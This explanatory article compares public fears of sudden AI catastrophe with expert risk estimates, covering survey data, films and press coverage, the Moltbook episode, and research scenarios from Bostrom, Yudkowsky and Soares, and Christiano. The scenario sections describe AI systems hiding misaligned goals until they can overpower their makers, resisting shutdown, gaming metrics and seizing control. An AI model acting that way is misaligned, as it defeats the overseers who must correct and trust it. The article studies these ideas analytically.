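# Public fear of sudden AI catastrophe and expert estimates of the risk

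## What do "singularity" and "AI catastrophe" mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Researchers have discussed it on and off since the 1950s, and pollsters now ask the public about it. Many people picture a sudden event in which a machine becomes conscious, turns on its makers and ends humanity. People who study AI describe a wider set of outcomes, some of them slow, and they disagree greatly about the odds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists as the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun put it at effectively zero.

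Such numbers differ partly because people disagree about machines, and partly because they use "singularity", "catastrophe", "doom" and "extinction" almost interchangeably, though the terms mean quite different things.

### The singularity, from Good to Kurzweil

The argument behind the singularity came from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

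The word "explosion" assumes that the waits between generations of machines get shorter. Suppose the first machine needs twelve months to design its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as its designer. The waits are then twelve months, six, three and so on, and their total stays below 24 months however many generations follow. But Good's argument doesn't guarantee that the waits will halve. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, they may stay level or grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) therefore uses the modern term, recursive self-improvement, for any process in which AI systems build or improve AI systems, whether it explodes, only multiplies the speed of progress, or dies out.

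Good was at first somewhat optimistic. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Writers who quote him tend to leave that sentence out, as the documentary film-maker James Barrat noted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but writers tend to omit that condition too. By 1998 he had lost confidence that the condition would be met. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing machines from taking over.

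Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present sense at a symposium in March 1993. Good never used the word. Vinge had found it in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and our existing models of the world stop working. The claim is mainly about what we can know. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, whose work is to extrapolate, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Besides AI, he listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain as possible routes to the singularity.

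If the singularity is strictly a point beyond which nobody can predict events, it gives no more reason to expect ruin than paradise. But Vinge did make predictions. He wrote in his abstract that "the human era will be ended" shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives, and he thought the change might come in the blink of an eye. Yet he called physical extinction only "one possibility" and suggested that it might not be the scariest. In another version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he also described the best case he could think of, a golden age in which humans become their own successors and can live about as long as the universe allows.

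The inventor Ray Kurzweil is at the hopeful end of that range. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He called this period "neither utopian nor dystopian", but his predictions were optimistic. People would merge with their machines, understand their own minds, and live as long as they wanted. Growth rates would look vertical to an unenhanced human but would still be finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, published nearly two decades later, Kurzweil kept his date of about 2045 and explained that he uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current intelligence. He expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt, which would make this inability temporary.

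This version also reached general readers. In October 2005, The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* explained the singularity through Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with machines and live very long lives, with no suggestion of a massacre. It noted that his book topped Amazon's science bestseller list.

In common speech, though, "the singularity" now often means the moment when machines take over. The older texts suggest how the meaning could have shifted, but they cannot show how often readers made that shift. Vinge's short essay discussed both the loss of foresight and the end of the human era. Barrat's book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, and his chapter on Good ends with the conviction that the intelligence explosion will not end well. A reader who meets the word there, and who has seen films about rebellious machines,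 can easily think it refers to a disaster rather than a limit on prediction.

Technical writers still distinguish between the terms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the singularity as a hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process leading to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism driving that process. None of these definitions includes human deaths.

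### Speed, suddenness and scale

The popular picture of AI catastrophe assumes that AI improves very fast, that the harm comes all at once, and that it reaches everybody. Each of these can vary without the others.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People in the field call a takeoff fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. A fast takeoff would not necessarily cause sudden harm, because AI systems might become vastly superhuman within months but gain influence over a generation, as people hand them one job after another. Harm could also come suddenly after a slow takeoff, if systems that had improved for thirty years seized power in a week.

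Sudden harm can also be limited. Software that shut down a country's power grid overnight might kill thousands of people without changing humanity's long-run prospects. Total harm can happen gradually, and need not involve any event that looks like an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), attributes the danger to the interaction of many social systems, each of which drifts away from human influence.

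If a pollster asks only about "an AI catastrophe", the answer depends on what the respondent imagines. The same person may find a robot uprising absurd and a slow, permanent loss of control quite likely.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction is the death of all human beings. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human control over events, with or without deaths. The definitions overlap, but a person's estimate of the risk can change a lot depending on which one the question uses.

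The same beliefs can produce different risk estimates, depending on which outcome a person is asked about. For example, a hypothetical respondent might see a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, a 5% chance that people survive but live badly forever under systems they cannot change, and a 3% chance that humans permanently lose control to machines that look after them well. The remaining 90% covers everything else. She would answer 2% if asked about extinction. If asked about existential catastrophe, she would answer 7%, or 10% if she thinks permanent loss of control ruins humanity's prospects even when people live comfortably. She would answer 10% if asked about disempowerment, because all three outcomes leave humans without control.

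The best-known survey question combines two of these terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The invented respondent would probably say 7%. Nobody could tell from that answer that she put extinction at 2%, so a headline that reports the results as the chance that AI "kills us all" overstates what the researchers were asked to estimate.

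"Catastrophic" is an even looser term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough software failure might cause such losses without killing anyone. These estimates are more than twice the median answer of 5% that AI researchers gave to the extinction-or-disempowerment question, even though that question had no deadline. The two studies also questioned different people in different years, so the definition can't explain the whole difference, but I expect it explains much of it.

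The same problem affects "P(doom)", the half-joking name for a person's stated probability that AI ends in disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* introduces it as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but quotes a definition in a footnote that covers any existentially catastrophic outcome from AI. The invented respondent's P(doom) is 2% under the first definition and at least 7% under the second. Public figures who give their P(doom) in interviews seldom define it.

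"Extinction" was the term that reached the news. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single 22-word sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The hundreds of signatories included Kurzweil, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The New York Times and The Washington Post both put "risk of extinction" in their headlines.

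Critics replied that the known harms of existing systems deserved more attention, and that the companies stood to gain if the public overrated their products. The sentence contains no probability, date or account of how AI would kill anyone, which made it easy for people with very different views to sign and left readers to imagine the mechanism themselves. By late 2026, the question of AI-caused extinction had moved from the margins into mainstream scientific and policy debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

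### Whose estimate counts as expert?

Studies of this risk mostly compare three groups. The public means ordinary residents of a country, ideally sampled to resemble the whole population. AI researchers are people who publish on AI systems or build them, whether or not they study the dangers. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Some forecasting studies add domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of one particular risk.

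The term "the public" also needs care, because people who attend an event about AI risk are a poor guide to the views of people who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event gave an average answer of 50.5% to a version of the Grace question before the event began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the wording and the answer options.

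"Expert" is the more contested label. Someone can be very good at training neural networks without ever having thought about whether a much more capable network would stay under control, in the way that a good programmer may know little about computer security. Field tried to measure this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The term names a basic idea in the study of AI risk: systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which does not fit its own table.)

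Field concluded that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. His data are consistent with this but do not establish it. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, and causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Respondents could also have the idea without knowing the term. In the same sample, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. About one in ten people replied, so those already interested in the topic were probably over-represented.

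Estimates from specialists in AI risk may be biased, because many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters don't have that problem, but their record comes from questions that resolved within a short time, and nobody has a record on human extinction. So no group's number can simply be adopted as the expert answer, and it helps to know which kind of expert gave any "expert estimate".

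### Median, mean and the share above a threshold

Suppose ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 80%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers (1% and 5%), or 3%. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people, 155 divided by 10, or 15.5%. The mode is the most common answer, 1%. A reporter could truthfully summarise the answers with any of these three figures.

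The mean is so much higher because two people account for 130 of the 155 points. If the most worried person moved from 80 to 100, the mean would rise to 17.5% and the median would not change. Neither figure is the true one, since the median describes a person in the middle of the group and ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, while the mean gives every answer its full weight, including careless ones.

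Researchers also report the share of people whose answers reach a threshold, and that share can depend on whether answers exactly at the threshold count. Three of the ten people give 10% or more, but only two give more than 10%. The difference can be noticeable in a real survey because round numbers like 10 are popular answers.

Real answers are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment. Depending on the question's wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the risk above 10%.

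## How do films, novels and news reports picture an AI disaster?

Playwrights, novelists and film-makers were depicting AI disasters decades before anyone polled the public about the odds. Several of the most famous works only partly fit the popular picture of a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers, and some stories about AI going wrong contain no war.

### Five famous stories

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His robots are factory-made workers of artificial flesh who look like people. Over about ten years the factory sells them all over the world, governments arm them as soldiers, and humans stop working and then stop having children. A scientist at the factory secretly makes some robots more like people, and these robots come to resent their masters. One of them, Radius, says he wants to be a master himself. The robots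 revolt everywhere, using the weapons people gave them, and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands. The robots nearly die out too, because the instructions for making new ones have burned, but two of them fall in love and Alquist sends them off as a new Adam and Eve.

The disaster in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) kills four of the five crew members of a spaceship bound for Jupiter and endangers nobody on Earth. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the ship, reports a fault in a part that turns out to work perfectly. Two astronauts discuss disconnecting HAL, who reads their lips. He kills one of them outside the ship, switches off the life support of three others in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back in, saying the mission is too important for the crew to put at risk. Bowman gets in through an emergency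 airlock and removes HAL's memory one module at a time.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer inside a mountain, because a machine won't panic and nobody can tamper with it there. Almost as soon as it starts up, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian. The two computers exchange simple mathematics and soon share a language that no human can follow. When the governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Engineers then secretly try to disarm the warheads, and Colossus detonates some in their silos. Colossus acts on its instructions to prevent war, not out of hatred, and concludes that the best way to do so is to rule the world. The film ends with most people alive but Colossus in charge, so it depicts disempowerment rather than extinction.

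James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) also start with an American defence computer. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, learns faster and faster, and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia will fire back, and three billion people die. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet saw all people as a threat and decided their fate in a microsecond. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a collection of test questions for robots, restates this more drily as a problem in which a defence network has worked out that its creators are the greatest threat to global stability. By 2029, after decades of fighting Skynet's robots, the survivors have nearly won, so Skynet sends a robot back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

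In Lana and Lilly Wachowski's *The Matrix* (1999), machines have already won a war against humans. A resistance leader tells the hero that people in the early twenty-first century built an AI, that it produced a race of machines, and that nobody remembers who struck first. Humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines then began to farm humans for energy, keeping them quiet inside a simulation of 1999, and billions of people survive only because the machines need them. One free city fights on and gets a truce at the end of the third film.

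### Why the Terminator's plot suits the screen

Six features recur in these stories: a moment of awakening, a single identifiable machine, hatred or fear as its motive, robot bodies, open war, and a fight that humans can win. Only the Terminator films have all six, so what people call the Hollywood picture of AI is largely the plot of one franchise. Among the other stories, HAL has no army, Colossus has no body or grudge, the machines of *The Matrix* are a civilisation rather than a single machine, and the humans in *R.U.R.* lose.

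Each feature makes the writer's job easier. An awakening provides a scene in which the danger begins and gives the villain a point of view. A single machine gives the hero something to find and switch off, and audiences understand fear and resentment as motives without explanation. A war supplies the action. The possibility of victory keeps the audience watching and leaves survivors for a sequel. Extinction without warning makes a poor plot, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the term "good-story bias" for people's tendency to overrate scenarios that make a good one.

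The robot bodies have a more practical explanation. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written after four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, artists and officials, points out that film and television need bodies to show, and that the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. People also treat themselves as the model of an intelligent being and tend to imagine machines doing human jobs. Writers find dystopias easier to make engaging because stories favour conflict and a perfect world is dull to read about.

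Studios then keep the pattern going for financial reasons, by approving films that resemble earlier successes. The report quotes Lana Wachowski's complaint that "originality cannot be economically modelled". Even Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the famous attempt to write safe robots, served the plot. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, calls them "a storytelling device" in the university's *From Homer to HAL*, and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

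The usual picture of an intelligent machine varies by country. The Royal Society notes that in Britain it is the Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat who is a boy's friend. Japanese stories mostly give their machines bodies too, so having a body isn't enough to make a machine frightening.

### Stories without a war

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, talk through screens, and depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food and company. They come to worship it and, over the years, forget how to repair it. Small faults multiply until the Machine fails and they die, without it ever becoming conscious or turning against them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) groups Forster's story with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* and John W. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935), in which a self-improving machine looks after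 a human-like race until its members can no longer look after themselves. Campbell's machine notices the harm it is doing and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently again.

Other machines do harm by obeying too well. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They forbid anything that could cause injury, including nearly everything people enjoy, and use medical treatment to make anyone who objects feel happy about it. Nobody in the story acts out of hatred, and people get no chance to fight back. Humanity survives in comfort but permanently loses control.

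In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a fast takeoff causes heartbreak but no disaster. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, a talking operating system. She develops so quickly that she is soon holding thousands of conversations at once and finds human speech painfully slow. She and the other operating systems then leave. Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) has a humanoid robot but no war. Ava, a robot whose maker keeps her locked up, tricks a visiting programmer into believing she loves him and uses him to escape. She helps to kill her maker and leaves the programmer trapped.

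### Four hopes and four fears

A handful of famous titles can't show how common each kind of story is. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped the main themes into four pairs, each a hope and its corresponding fear. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains how each hope can turn into its fear, and describes the scheme as one for English-language Western stories.

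| Hope | Fear | How the hope goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer and healthier lives | Inhumanity | People change themselves so much that they become more machine than human |
| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence | Machines leave people with nothing useful to do |
| Gratification: machines that meet every desire | Alienation | People prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | The machines that gave people power turn on them |

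Cave and Dihal link the hope and the fear in each pair through control. People are hopeful while they control the machine and become afraid when they lose that control. The Royal Society describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that also found control and its loss to be a recurring theme in films about AI.

The scheme explains why so many of the killer computers start out as military systems. The makers of Colossus and Skynet sought dominance through a weapon that no enemy could match. *R.U.R.* begins with the hope of ease, and its humans become obsolete before they face an uprising. *The Machine Stops* and *Her* are mostly about alienation. Uprising is the only one of the four fears that requires machines to attack people.

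The paper also argues that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology. That is plausible, but a catalogue of stories can't measure this influence. The Royal Society suggests that politicians may respond to a story because voters find it convincing or because they believe it themselves. It had only interviews and other qualitative evidence of how science fiction affects AI researchers, and called for a large survey.

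### How often the press writes about extinction

Reporters were writing about machine takeover when hardly any computers existed. Oxford University Press (2018) describes on its blog how newspapers covered Alan Turing's early machines. One article warned that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products", and when a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Journalists still make similar comparisons. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers in one of its studies compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

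Extinction takes up a fairly small part of the coverage, however. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described effects of AI and to summarise the harms, which gave 47,731 descriptions of harm from 16,312 articles. They sorted the harms into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks and behind risks to society, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, and risks to people's thinking.

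That ranking has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't read almost three quarters of the articles on their list because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing pages, and all the articles were in English. The sample also ends well before the AI security incidents of summer 2026, so the order may have changed since. It may also differ between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which used a different list of risks, found that coverage varied by country for every category except privacy and security.

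Much of the press has been fairly cheerful about AI. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, discussed a review of 30 studies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an essay that the Nieman Foundation republished in May 2024. Most of the studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen acknowledged plenty of sensational coverage of killer robots and possible existential risks, but he thought the larger problem was journalists who take the industry's claims at face value. Readers may well remember the killer robots better than the business pages, but these counts of articles don't measure what readers remember.

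### How often the press prints the Terminator

The claim that newspapers keep printing pictures of the Terminator is popular, but the evidence for it is thin. The Royal Society wrote that in the UK the Terminator is "the image of choice" for many news outlets when they discuss AI safety. It gave no count, and it listed a systematic study of recurrent images as work still to be done. For military AI, AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes white or metallic humanoids that hold weapons, march in ranks or press nuclear buttons, often with red eyes and often from stock picture libraries. These examples don't show how common such images are in the coverage.

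In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues (2025) coded 818 pictures from 589 articles about AI, published in six German newspapers and magazines either in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release. The pictures showed people more often than robots. An earlier comparison that they summarise found people in 72% of the AI pictures in The New York Times and 85% of those in China Daily, but when these papers illustrated an AI application, they typically showed a humanoid robot. A third study used a computer to sort pictures from a website that collects AI news. It found that robots were the most common type of picture and became more common between 2015 and 2019.

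The choice of outlet probably explains part of the disagreement. The German study covered only the serious press, because tabloids had published few illustrated articles about AI in those periods. The subject must matter too, since an article about a new chatbot can include a photo of the company's chief executive, while an article about extinction has no obvious person to show. The Terminator may well dominate illustrations of articles about AI safety but be rare in those about AI generally.

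### Two episodes of machines "getting out of hand"

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published a paper about chatbots that bargained with each other over hats, books and balls. They first trained the programs on negotiations between people, then let them practise against each other and rewarded good deals. The reward did not depend on using readable English. When both programs kept learning during practice, their messages drifted from ordinary language into strings of repeated words. The researchers solved the problem by keeping one program fixed, so the other had to keep using language that worked with a partner trained on human negotiations.

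At the end of July, news sites in many countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. The story closely resembles the scene where Colossus and Guardian start talking. But the programs could only divide up a few objects, and their gibberish was useless to Facebook, which wanted chatbots that could talk to people. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

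The Moltbook affair was larger and harder to explain. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for their owners. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). In their posts, the agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about lobsters called Crustafarianism, announced that humanity was obsolete and seemed to plan a private language. Screenshots spread worldwide, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

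Outsiders soon found people behind many of the agents. The security firm Wiz found that the site had left its database open, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the open database to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site.

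Li then tried to distinguish agents that acted on their own from those that people prompted. The software behind most agents wakes them regularly, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at a steady rhythm. Li measured this rhythm by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent whose gaps average four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. One that posts three times in ten minutes and then again a day later scores well above 1. Li took scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human involvement. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

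Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes, and none had a clearly regular posting rhythm. The claims of consciousness, the lobster religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The hostile manifestos, which were the posts most like Skynet, began with an account in the middle range. These manifestos made up only 0.43% of posts before a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours, and 0.06% afterwards.

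This supports a good deal of scepticism about Moltbook, but not enough to justify Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". An agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and hostile posts may have dwindled because people tired of the joke. Li found no relation between how regularly an agent posted and either the content of its posts or its owner's profile, so the method depends on what happened when the site came back. Li gives contradictory accounts of this, first reporting that irregular agents returned first because regular ones had to wait for their owners to log them in, and later that regular agents returned first because they needed no such help. The open database and the invented screenshots are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the timing.

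Some researchers accepted Moltbook's description of itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats it as a society with "no human users in the interaction loop", which is hard to reconcile with the open database. Other research found a rather ordinary social network. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked agents by how often they linked others together. The top agent described itself as a cultural publication covering fashion and music, and other high-ranking agents offered cryptocurrency tips or help launching new tokens. In September, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined how owners keep their agents' posts from becoming repetitive. By then, one agent described itself as its owner's agent and "not an independent voice".

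### The picture in 2025 and 2026

Recent popular stories have changed the AI more than the plot. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, released in May 2025, the enemy is a bodiless AI called the Entity. It spreads false information, attracts human followers and takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another, aiming to wipe out humanity. The story still has a countdown and a single villain with a will of its own, and the heroes still trap it at the last moment.

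*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in April 2025, departs further from the films. It is a forecast told as a month-by-month story, and it reached readers far outside the field, including JD Vance, the American vice-president, who told an interviewer that May that he had read it. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI systems to speed up its own research until the systems far surpass people. The systems acquire goals that their makers didn't intend, gradually rather than in a moment of awakening, and learn to hide them.

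The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on because it fears a Chinese competitor. The AI systems make themselves useful and popular for years, build a robot economy, and in 2030 release biological weapons because people have become an obstacle. Most people die within hours. There are robots, but no war and no serious resistance. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and replaces the deceptive system with one it can supervise. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a small committee of officials and executives controls the most powerful technology in the world.

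## What scenarios do researchers discuss, and how do they differ from the films?

Like *AI 2027*, most scenarios in the research literature have no awakening and no war that humans might win, but they otherwise have little in common. In some, a single AI system takes over within days. In others, no system takes over, and people lose control gradually over several decades because machines replace them in every job that gave them influence.

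### A fast takeover by a superintelligence

The best-known version of the fast scenario comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine reaches roughly human ability and then improves very quickly, perhaps by redesigning itself. Bostrom called this takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, which would leave people almost no time to respond. The first machine to get that far may have such a lead that no government or rival machine can stop it. If its goals differ from what its makers intended, it has good reason to hide this while they can still switch it off, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to overcome them.

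An AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains that the argument for this usually relies on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial one. Instrumental convergence is the idea that even a trivial goal would give the machine reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources.

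In Bostrom's example from 2003, a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain material that it could turn into paperclips. It would therefore have reason to kill everybody even if it had no feelings about them. In a similar example, which a well-known AI textbook attributes to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

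The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine needs general intelligence to outwit humanity, and a generally intelligent being could presumably reflect on its goals and change them. But the orthogonality thesis holds only if intelligence means skill at reaching whatever goals one already has. Defenders of the thesis answer that a machine could understand why people object to its goal and still have no reason to care.

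Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further than Bostrom, who described a danger. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", which Lawfare quotes as their central claim.

Their case begins with how engineers make modern AI. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. Training adjusts them automatically and repeatedly to improve the model's answers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares the process to growing a plant, which takes water and sunlight but little knowledge of its DNA. The engineers get a system that works, but they can't read its goals from the weights.

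Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training can reward a behaviour without creating the intended motive. Evolution favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but people now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which contains no energy. Similarly, developers might reward a system whenever people express approval, and end up with one that pursues those expressions regardless of people's wellbeing. With enough power, it could drug people into looking happy. Yudkowsky and Soares think its actual preferences would probably be stranger and harder to foresee than that.

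They expect such a system to destroy humanity as a side effect. Most people wish orangutans no harm, but people still clear their forests for the land. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, rejects the hope that a superintelligence might keep humans around as workers or trading partners, or leave them a small part of the universe out of mild goodwill. It argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that the machine probably wouldn't care about people even slightly.

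The argument doesn't depend on consciousness either. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, another page on the website, explains that the book never discusses consciousness and defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. The authors guess that a superintelligence would work without subjective experience, just as a robot arm works without the blood a human arm needs, but they add that their argument would hold even if this guess were wrong.

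*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the chess program Stockfish to explain why humanity would lose to an AI. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict any of its moves. A machine could begin to affect the physical world through people it pays or blackmails. The book includes an invented story about an AI called Sable, which wins even though it is closer to a very gifted human than to a god. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written to accompany a video version, mentions that the book's story includes a global pandemic in several waves.

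Reviewers have criticized the gaps between these steps. Collier's *More Was Possible* finds examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book never fully explains. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables instead of evidence, though Mechanize works on automating jobs and has a commercial interest in the answer. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because Stockfish plays a game with fixed rules in which both players see the whole board. A machine trying to overpower humanity would need materials, factories and experiments, and it couldn't run all of those as fast as it could think. The book's argument about motives is stronger. It gives good reasons to doubt that training produces exactly the goals developers want, but a system could have different goals without having any that would lead it to kill everyone.

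### Christiano's whimper and bang

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, described a slow version of AI failure and an abrupt one. He thought that real failure would probably look different from the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The slow version, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce crime and judges it by the number of crimes that people report. At first the system prevents burglaries, and the number falls. Later it finds that discouraging people from reporting burglaries lowers the number more easily. Companies and politicians likewise use machines that are very good at raising profits and approval ratings. People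 sense that something has gone wrong, but the numbers look excellent and fewer and fewer people understand how anything works.

In the abrupt version, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, though their developers never intend this. Performing well in training helps such a system gain influence, because that is how it gets used, so training may favour these systems by accident. They behave well as long as doing so serves their goal. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large technical failure strikes a society that already relies on them, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. They might, for example, fail to carry out a general's order.

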